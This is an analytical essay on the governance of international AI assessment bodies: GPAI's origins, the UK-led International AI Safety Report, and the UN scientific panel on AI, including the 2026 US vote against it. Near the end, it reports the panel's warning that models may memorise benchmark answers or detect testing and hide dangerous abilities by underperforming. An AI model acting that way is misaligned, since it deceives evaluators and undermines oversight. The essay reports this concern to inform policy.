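Without the plans, the panel can still assess a range of possible wars, from a few explosions to a full exchange. But a government that keeps its plans secret can call these scenarios unrealistic, and readers will have no way to check that claim.

Opponents can also ignore the report. After the panel's members were announced, the British government still said the panel would provide no new evidence and would not help achieve a world without nuclear weapons, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. Betre and colleagues want sympathetic governments to prepare an audience for the report by appointing a contact among their own scientists and asking their national academies for research plans. They also suggest inviting the panel to brief the next preparatory meeting of the NPT's parties. The World Health Organization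 is also studying the effects of nuclear war on public health, so opponents would have to dismiss reports from two institutions.

The General Assembly can welcome the panel's findings in 2027 by majority vote, even if the nuclear-armed states object. NPT conferences decide by consensus, so Britain, France and Russia, which all belong to the treaty, could each keep any endorsement of the report out of a conference's final document. Four states similarly stopped the climate treaty's scientific body from welcoming the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming.

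## The first proposal for an international AI panel, 2018–2020

In 2018, Canada and France proposed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), the first international panel on the technology, through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The G7 never votes, so the panel's supporters could not outvote opponents there, as Ireland and New Zealand could when they sought a panel on nuclear war. The United States stayed out for nearly two years. By the time it joined in May 2020, the IPAI had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and its founders no longer promised any scientific assessments.

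### A panel modelled on the IPCC

In June 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an international study group on AI. The group was meant to bring together experts from government, industry and civil society and become the global reference on AI, according to *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. That December the two governments announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* later reported.

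The Prime Minister of Canada published a mandate under which the panel would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". Its experts would cover subjects including scientific advances, economic change, human rights and geopolitics. They would also guide AI policy and the "responsible adoption" of AI, so Canada and France wanted more than an assessment body.

The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* was published in May 2019 as a draft for participants to sign. Participants would help make the panel "a global point of reference" for research results on AI, support responsible AI, and follow work done elsewhere to find gaps. They would also commit to ten shared values in their own use of AI, including human rights, open data and software, democratic institutions and the free market.

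In a draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the French government expected participating countries to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, which is more than governments promise when they accept an IPCC report.

Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union expressed interest in the panel, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Apart from Canada and France, which proposed the panel, the United States was the only G7 member not listed.

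### Why the United States stayed out

American officials argued that the panel would focus too much on regulation and so hamper innovation. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, said in the Fox News article *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics* that the plan had been "overly focused on regulation" and had neglected research and commercialisation. His deputy, Lynne Parker, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed".

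Parker also thought it would duplicate the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 36 countries with advanced economies. The OECD already had a network of AI experts and had drawn up AI principles, which the United States had endorsed and Parker considered not too restrictive.

The panel's advice would not have bound governments or companies, but the Americans had reason to expect that rules would follow. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, told WIRED that western countries needed common rules if they did not want a "Chinese model" of AI. Andrew Wyckoff, who then directed the OECD's science and technology work, writes in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) that Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach.

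The complaint about duplication looks fairly sincere, because the United States later supported a central role for the OECD. The United States was also forum shifting, since Parker preferred the OECD partly for its light principles.

France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, but it needed American agreement to do so. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders merely "acknowledge" the Canadian and French initiative, along with "other related initiatives".

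No rule stopped the other countries from going ahead by themselves. WIRED reported that by January 2020 the other six G7 members and several more countries were meeting every two weeks and hoped to launch the panel early that year. Some had been slow to commit. In November 2019 Koichi Akaishi, a Japanese vice-minister, said Japan had not yet joined the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear" (Science|Business, *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council*, 2019).

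### What changed before the United States joined

The panel had become the Global Partnership on AI by the Biarritz summit. Wyckoff says the name changed because the United States was a member and the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But the United States joined nine months after the summit, so he can only be right if Canada and France changed the name to persuade it to join.

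They also settled much of GPAI's structure before the United States joined. By November 2019 they planned to give the OECD the secretariat, which partly answered the objection about duplication. They planned four working groups, including one on innovation and commercialisation, which Kratsios thought they had neglected. Malik Ghallab, a French roboticist who helped plan GPAI, said in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the IPCC had inspired GPAI but that GPAI should work differently.

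Kratsios said the United States decided to join because of a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. He told the Associated Press that American officials had worked hard to make clear that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. Wyckoff writes that some large European governments also wanted to leave policy to officials meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and expected GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying it out.

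By 2020 the United States also wanted allies against Chinese influence over AI. In an article that the White House republished in part as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), Kratsios cited reports that the Chinese Communist Party was using AI to find and punish critics of its response to Covid-19. He told Fox News that China "will not be able to join" GPAI. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020), he compared the partnership to earlier American-led efforts to contain Chinese influence over 5G networks.

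Kratsios also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape facial recognition standards at the UN. If GPAI set no standards itself, it could hardly have countered them, so its main value to the United States was probably diplomatic.

Others besides Kratsios wanted a body that China would find hard to join. The 2019 draft would have committed participants to a free press and democratic institutions, which China could hardly have accepted. But without China, GPAI could not be the global point of reference that Trudeau and Macron had promised.

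### The draft declaration and the founding statement

On 28 May 2020, G7 ministers agreed to launch GPAI. Fourteen countries and the European Union issued the founding statement on 15 June, which the British government published as *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The statement differs from the 2019 draft.

| Subject | Draft declaration, May 2019 | Founding statement, June 2020 |
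|---|---|---|
| Main task | Become "a global point of reference" for understanding and sharing research results | "Bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied activities |
| Guidance on responsible AI | Covers development, use and adoption | Covers development and use |
| Work done elsewhere | Monitor it and identify gaps | Not mentioned |
| Values | Ten, each set out in the text | Human rights, fundamental freedoms and democratic values, as elaborated by the OECD |
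| Role of the OECD | Not mentioned | Hosts the secretariat and provides leadership on policy |
| Topics | None assigned to working groups | Four working groups, plus the response to Covid-19 |
| Review | Within three years of the launch | No date |

Some of these differences matter little. GPAI later restored the clause on monitoring other work almost word for word in its own *What we do*. The founders replaced a new list of values with a reference to the OECD's principles, which the United States had already endorsed.

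The change to the main task matters more. Neither text mentions reports or assessments. Canada had promised them in December 2018, but they were missing from the draft declaration by May 2019, a year before the United States joined. The omission may not have been deliberate. The draft left the details to separate terms of reference, and a body meant to be a global point of reference for research would presumably have had to publish something.

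By June 2020 the founders had dropped the "point of reference" as well. They still expected GPAI's "scientific and technical work" to strengthen the evidence for policy. But they did not ask anyone to survey the whole field, set out where experts disagreed or report at regular intervals, and they did not promise to consider and advance the experts' conclusions. Experts might still assess the science, but only in the course of a project.

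### What GPAI produced

By March 2024 GPAI had 29 members and about 150 experts, according to the *Activity Report* of CEIMIA (2025), the Montreal centre that supported their work. The experts spent much of their time on separate practical projects. One project recommended ways to use AI to respond to climate change and protect biodiversity, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*. Another dealt with the governance of social media, including the systems that recommend posts to users. CEIMIA's *2023 GPAI Summit project retrospective* also describes work on data trusts, institutions through which communities control how others use their data. Part of that work concerned migration caused by climate change around Lake Chad.

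The experts also wrote annual reports, some with recommendations to governments. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) carries a notice that it reflects the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily the views of GPAI or its members. This let the experts write what they thought, but it also made their reports easy for governments to ignore.

Wyckoff complains in his Brookings commentary of "a dearth of useful outputs". He writes that many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy and became frustrated when governments asked for tools. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the uncertain funding led to frequent staff changes. The centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France controlled it.

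Wyckoff is not neutral, because he had worked for the organisation that absorbed GPAI. But if he is right about money and control, Canada and France caused much of the trouble. The United States and the European governments that sided with it were more responsible for the disagreement over policy recommendations.

### The merger with the OECD

The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and the members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended it by six months while a working group considered whether to move the secretariat elsewhere or merge GPAI with the OECD's own AI work. Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, on terms set out in a concept note (GPAI, 2024). The combined body had 44 member countries, but *Two global AI initiatives merge* (Science|Business, 2024) said GPAI had become "just another programme at the OECD".

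The merger made GPAI cheaper and its funding steadier. Members that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would owe €20,000 a year, down from €54,000.

It also gave governments firm control over what GPAI publishes. Under the concept note, OECD staff write the reports in consultation with the experts, and a plenary of governments decides by consensus whether to approve them. The experts' representatives can speak there but take no part in the decision. One government can therefore block a whole report from appearing under GPAI's name. Governments have less control over the IPCC's chapters. GPAI's experts may publish other work under a related brand after members have had three weeks to comment on the proposal, but they must find other funding for it.

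The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now lists 46 countries and the European Union, including the United States, which later voted against a UN scientific panel on AI. China is not listed, but Saudi Arabia has joined since the merger, so being undemocratic does not by itself exclude a country.

### What American membership cost and what it was worth

A critic could blame one holdout for turning the proposed IPCC for AI into a collection of pilot projects. Kratsios's account supports this criticism on policy, since he took credit for keeping GPAI out of policy-making, but the criticism is less convincing on scientific assessment. In their interviews, he and Parker complained about regulation and duplication, and neither objected to experts reviewing the science. Canada and France could have met the complaint about regulation by offering a panel that published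 assessments and gave no policy advice. Kratsios, O and Wyckoff don't mention such an offer in their accounts.

But the negotiations were private, and American officials may have asked for more than they admitted in public. If Wyckoff is right that they disliked any association with the IPCC, they would probably have resisted regular assessments too.

Supporters of the compromise can reply that a panel without the United States would have meant little, because so many leading AI companies were American. Kay Mathiesen, a computer ethicist at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that American involvement was important partly for this reason. But the founders did not require governments or companies to give GPAI any evidence, so American membership did not give it access to what those companies knew. Science|Business judged in 2024 that the United States had supported GPAI only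 weakly.

The other governments could have started without the United States, which could still have joined later. They had prominent researchers of their own, including the Canadian pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and could have drawn on the large amount of AI research that companies and universities then published openly. To bring in the United States, Canada and France gave up the regular assessments that had been the best reason to copy the IPCC, and the new member contributed little. They might have done better if they had decided early on that assessment was the one task they would not give up.

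## The International AI Safety Report: governments advise but do not approve

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report surveys research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks. The British government commissioned the report in November 2023 and gave a scientist, Yoshua Bengio, the final say over the text. Other governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but those governments do not vote on the report or approve it. The United States therefore could not stop the 2026 edition by declining to support it.

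### The commission at Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a year after ChatGPT's release, which had made governments more anxious about advanced AI. There it launched a "State of the Science" report with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). China took part from the start, although the Global Partnership on AI had excluded it.

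Britain published the report's rules three months after the summit. The other governments had agreed to a report but did not negotiate its mandate line by line. They had negotiated the Swiss drafts on solar geoengineering that way. Britain's report had governments' support and an adviser from each of them, unlike the report on solar geoengineering that UNEP commissioned without a resolution.

### How a draft becomes a report

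The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the International AI Safety Report. The Chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. He also appoints senior advisers, mostly academics. A secretariat at Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, handles the administration.

The EU, the UN and each country at the summit could nominate one person each to an Expert Advisory Panel, which had 32 members at first. Members advise on the report's scope, give feedback on drafts at two or more meetings, and receive a near-final version before publication. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and a member who still disagrees can have that view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

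Under the rules, the report can be published without the panel's agreement. In the IPCC, a delegation can block a sentence in a summary until the others give way or delete it. A government that objects to a sentence in Bengio's text can get its objection published, but the sentence stays unless he changes it.

This procedure is also much faster. The interim report came out six months after the summit, while an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years.

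The disadvantage is that governments do not commit to the findings in the way Bolin wanted the IPCC's members to. Each edition of the AI report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The closest thing to a commitment is an expectation, set out in the UK government's list of panel members (*International AI Safety Report*), that members will promote the findings at home.

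The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) goes too far when it claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. Several governments had nominated serving officials to the panel, and Japan had nominated the chief technology officer of Sony. These nominees commented on drafts, so governments and companies could influence the text, although the writers decided which comments to accept.

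Outsiders can't easily judge how much governments influenced the report. Unlike the IPCC, the AI report's team does not have to publish the comments on its drafts or the writers' replies. Readers learn of a disagreement only if a panel member asks to have it noted.

### Ireland's objection in 2024

Ciarán Seoighe, deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, was the panel's Irish member. In April 2024 he told the Business Post that the report would help governments avoid a late scramble to regulate AI, and promised that its guidance would be broad (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*).

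The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared the following month. A section at the back headed "Differing views" contained two objections from Seoighe and none from other panel members.

He first objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text described the future of AI as undecided. But he thought the language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

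His second objection was to the report's scope. He wanted later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the way people get information, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments before companies deploy AI systems a significant omission.

Bengio could publish without satisfying Seoighe. Under line-by-line approval, Ireland could have held out for milder wording, and other governments would probably have asked for changes in return. Instead, the writers kept their text, and readers could compare it with the objection. Seoighe was still on the panel in July 2025.

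The complaint about tone was partly about the mandate, since a report limited to risks will seem gloomier than one that also weighs benefits. The executive summary had tried to offset this by ending with the point that societies and governments will determine the future of AI. Seoighe may have won other changes before the near-final draft, but outsiders cannot tell without the panel's comments.

His request for a wider scope had little lasting effect. By 2026 the writers had narrowed the report and left human rights largely to other assessments.

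### The editions of 2025 and 2026

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026, before a summit in India.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a panel member | 30 | 30 | 29 |
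| Organisations with a panel member | EU, UN | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD |
| United States on the panel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts involved | 75 | About 100 | More than 100 |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm | Much the same | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |
| Role of companies | None, apart from published research | Reviewed a draft | 18 reviewed a draft |

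General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. The 2026 edition focuses on risks from these systems' most advanced capabilities, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. It still covers jobs and human autonomy, but no longer bias, privacy, copyright or environmental harm. Bengio said he narrowed its scope after long consultation, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

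The team also began to publish between editions. In October 2025 it released a short "Key Update", *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), which said that AI was moving too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025).

The 2026 edition of the report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A reader still relying on the previous edition would have had a figure that was too low by a factor of about three.

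Governments do not have to approve the updates or agree on when to publish them, so the team avoids the kind of deadlock that has held up the IPCC's timetable.

### The United States withdraws its support

The United States took part in the first two reports. Its panel member for the interim report was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025 the British government still listed an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The United States is the only one of the original 30 countries with no representative named in the 2026 edition.

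Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final one. The rules contain no signing ceremony or vote, so declining to sign probably meant staying off the published list of countries that had nominated a panel member.

The American government's reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been pulling back from international bodies, since President Trump had ordered withdrawals from 66 of them a few weeks earlier. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation.

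The report lost little of its American expertise. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. If the report had needed governments' consensus, the United States could have demanded changes in return for its support, as it did before joining the Global Partnership on AI.

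This was a harder test of the design than the Irish objection, but an attempt by the United States to stop the report would have been harder still. There is no public sign that it made one, for instance by pressing American companies not to review the report or other governments to leave the panel.

The absence of the United States may still reduce the report's influence. Most of the companies that reviewed the report and build leading models are American, and the US government, which is best placed to regulate them, has not put its name to the findings.

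### The power of the host and the Chair

Britain has more leverage over the report than any other government. Its civil servants advise Bengio on whom to recruit, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition came from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five from Mila in Montreal. If Britain withdrew its staff, the other governments would have to find replacements quickly or let the series lapse. British support has been steady so far, including through a change of government in 2024.

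Pouget and colleagues write that Britain set the rules unilaterally, while the British government maintains that the Chair and the panel agreed them. The government announced the panel and published the rules on the same day, according to its *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. Panel members may therefore have accepted the rules but probably had little chance to shape them. The rules called for a review before any later report. By July 2025, the official page for the rules and the panel, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), recorded only changes to the list of members.

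The rules also concentrate authority in one person, Bengio. He co-chairs the UN panel as well, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He has warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival, but Yann LeCun, an equally prominent researcher, dismisses that fear. A government that dislikes the findings can therefore attribute them to Bengio's personal views.

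The text of the interim report gives this criticism limited support. The report says that researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely course. But critics can raise doubts about the report without finding bias in its text, because the Chair has the final say on every sentence.

### Missing countries and private evidence

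Pouget and colleagues also criticised the report for involving only a few dozen countries, most of them rich. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 30 with a panel member in 2024. No other country had joined by 2026, though participation widened in less formal ways. The African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia reviewed the 2026 edition, and India's technology minister wrote a foreword that linked safety to fair access to computing power and data.

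His foreword touches on a difficulty with the report's scope. Many governments worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers, and a report on risks alone does not answer their main question. But Pouget and colleagues point out that a broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. They proposed a second, broader report under the UN so that this one could stay narrow. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope somewhat, which made it less useful to governments that mainly want to know how to use AI.

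Private evidence is harder to include. Companies hold much of the newest information on what their models can do and how people use them, but Pouget and colleagues found that the interim report had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. Bengio had excluded company representatives from the report to avoid conflicts of interest. The report still cited companies' published research, marking those references with an asterisk to flag the possible conflict.

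After the interim report, Bengio invited AI companies to submit evidence, and they have since reviewed drafts. Unlike the companies that withdrew from the world agriculture assessment, AI companies have no seats on a governing body to give up. But reviewing a draft does not require a company to disclose anything. It can correct mistakes that make its models look dangerous without mentioning those that make them look safe, and the writers have no way to check.

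### A temporary arrangement

The original mandate lasted about a year and covered a single report in two versions. Britain then agreed with the participating countries to keep running the secretariat until they found it a long-term international home, and Bengio agreed to remain Chair for 2025. Britain was still running the secretariat and Bengio was still Chair when the second edition came out in February 2026. In an interview with Transformer that day (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he said that events like the Indian summit help governments coordinate informally, but that he did not expect them to produce treaties.

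Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the report. The network of national AI safety institutes was a natural choice, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had experience of similar work but a limited membership. The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. Moving the report to any of them would mean renegotiating its rules, and governments could then ask for the power to approve it, which Britain never gave them.

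## The UN scientific panel on AI and the opposition of the United States

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, without a vote, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts who report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel had a mandate from an assembly of 193 states, whereas about 30 governments had nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost by 117 votes to 2.

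### From a proposal to a commitment

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. The body recommended an international scientific panel and a separate policy dialogue among governments in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) reports that, by the UN's count, 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international effort to govern AI.

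The advisory body reported in September 2024, and governments accepted both of its proposals that month in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a wider UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. A state that opposed the panel in 2025 therefore had to argue against a commitment the Assembly had already made, and most of the bargaining was over the panel's terms.

The Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators to lead the talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. They drafted on behalf of all member states, so the panel did not depend on one government continuing to sponsor it, unlike the proposed study of solar geoengineering, which had depended on Switzerland. The United Nations' official timetable, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists consultations from 17 January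 2025 and eight readings of the first two drafts.

### How the terms of reference changed

In their draft of 19 March, the co-facilitators proposed a 20-member expert committee and a 40-member advisory committee elected by the Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. By 15 May they had replaced both with one body of 40 experts, whose members an independent appointment committee would choose, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. A new "Plenary on AI" would have elected half of the appointment committee from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half.

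The co-facilitators dropped the appointment committee in their draft of 4 June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people and the General Assembly would appoint them. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, called the draft a "clear regression" because the organisation had considered the committee an important improvement.

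Some safeguards returned in the United Nations draft of 24 June, and the co-facilitators extended the ban on military subjects in the draft of 17 July. These were the main changes over the five months.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 experts and a 40-member advisory committee (March) | 40 experts (from May) |
| Appointment | Independent committee of 20 (May) | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list of 40 (from 4 June) |
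| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose them (4 June) | Candidates required to disclose them, and to keep doing so if appointed (24 June) |
| Limit per country | None (4 June) | Two members of one nationality (24 June), then two of one nationality or affiliation (August) |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts (March) | Opportunities, risks and impacts (from 4 June) |
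| Military uses | The preamble notes that the Compact covers the non-military domain (4 June) | The resolution excludes them (24 June), and so must the panel's activities (17 July) |
| Donations | Voluntary (4 June) | Voluntary, and made public (24 June) |

From 4 June the drafts also required the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts could describe the effects of a policy but not tell governments to adopt it.

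The March mandate, as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), includes the word "capabilities", which was later removed. The removal has made little difference in practice, though it could have mattered, since governments can hardly judge the risks of advanced AI without knowing what the systems can do. The panel's members still put capabilities at the centre of their first report, and no government seems to have challenged their right to do so.

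### What governments gave up for consensus

Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. He describes the main disputes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel, through which they could give administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely prevailed.

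The two sides agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance. They also distrusted the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money. Governments therefore limited the UN to administrative and logistical support. They were unwilling to place the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a working group of several agencies.

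Governments could not agree on how the panel should work. In the IPCC, governments meeting in plenary set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Resolution 79/325 leaves such rules to the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs. Oweke attributes this to "political expediency", because governments that could not settle on detailed principles adopted a vague text instead.

One advantage of the vagueness is that the AI panel has no plenary like the one in which Saudi Arabia and its allies held up the IPCC's timetable. Giving up the appointment committee did more harm, because it left the Secretary-General responsible for the list of members. The United States later attacked the way the UN had drawn up that list.

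Excluding military AI removed a subject that the major powers would have found very hard to agree on. But it also divides a single technology artificially. A model that finds flaws in software can help both criminals and armed forces, and the panel is allowed to examine only its civilian uses.

On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put their fourth revised draft under a "silence procedure", which meant the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), without a vote nearly six weeks later.

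Iraq, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" to reach agreement but had not compromised its priorities, above all help for its members in building their own AI expertise. The European Union welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence.

The United States did not block the resolution on the AI panel. The UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, mentions no American objection to the panel. The United States was willing to oppose other texts alone that morning. It called a vote on a biannual resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against.

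### Forty names for forty seats

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for candidates in September 2025, according to the research institute IISD, and more than 2,600 people applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Guterres then recommended 40 candidates.

The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each. Most are AI researchers, but the panel also includes an economist, a philosopher and a journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Ressa and Yoshua Bengio became co-chairs. The Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on data mining, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist at the University of Colorado.

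The limit of two members per nationality or affiliation prevents any government or company from filling the panel with its own people. Tech Policy Press's *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned that it could also shut out leading researchers. The limit is particularly tight for the United States, which has 5 percent of the seats and, by the panel's estimate, 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

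American companies are better represented on the panel than American citizens. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology firm. One of them, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind but is listed under France. Governments had wanted to protect the experts from companies' influence, and Oweke doubts this is possible while one member in ten works for such a company.

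### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The Assembly could have appointed them without a vote, as it did that afternoon for two members of a UN inspection body, one of them American. It approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

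The other 72 members did not vote, compared with 25 when the Assembly created the panel on nuclear war. If all 72 had voted no, the list would still have had a simple majority, by 117 to 74, but not two-thirds. There is little reason to think that so many governments secretly opposed it. Since the American allies voted yes, many of the absent states were probably developing countries, and the speaker for the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Some governments may have wanted to avoid offending the United States, and others may have had no delegate in the room.

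#### The American case

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and said she did so "with sovereignty in mind". She called the panel and the policy dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

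She also said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. She said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence to spread "controlled surveillance societies". As the world leader in AI, she said, the country meant to accelerate innovation, and it would support cooperation among like-minded countries. She criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

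The charge of overreach is weak as a description of the panel. The panel summarises research and is not allowed to recommend policies, and the UN Charter directs the Assembly to initiate studies. The United States had also let the Assembly create the panel without a vote. The charge makes more sense as a prediction that rules will follow once UN experts have described the dangers. American officials had the same fear about the Canadian and French panel in 2019.

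Authoritarian governments have few direct ways to control the panel's findings. Two of the 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, and governments do not approve the text. The complaint about transparency has more substance, because Guterres proposed exactly as many names as there were seats. Governments could accept or reject his list but not choose between candidates.

Lovelace's preference for like-minded countries also amounts to forum shifting. The United States would have much more influence in such a group than in the Assembly, and China would probably not be a member.

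#### Ukraine, Britain and China

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine's representative said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39.

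The resolution did not set out how the panel's members should write reports, use evidence or handle differences of opinion. Britain voted for it but asked the members to agree on these procedures and publish them. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Iran also called for the panel to listen to developing countries.

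### A report in six weeks

The panel first met on 3 March 2026. *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) reports that in April the panel was still preparing for its first meeting in person. On 1 July it published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures through May (United Nations transcript).

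The resolution confines the panel to synthesising existing research, and the panel cannot order a company to open its files. Its members explain that this matters because companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The members add that models may have memorised the answers to published tests. Models may also detect that they are being tested and hide a dangerous ability by performing badly, whether or not anyone instructed them to.

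The members still had to rely on test scores to show how quickly AI is improving.

| Test | Earlier best score | Latest score in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be very hard for AI | 8% | 45%, after 16 months |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions at doctoral level | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

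The members also cite research showing that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. They write that if this continues, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will soon finish work that takes programmers days or weeks.

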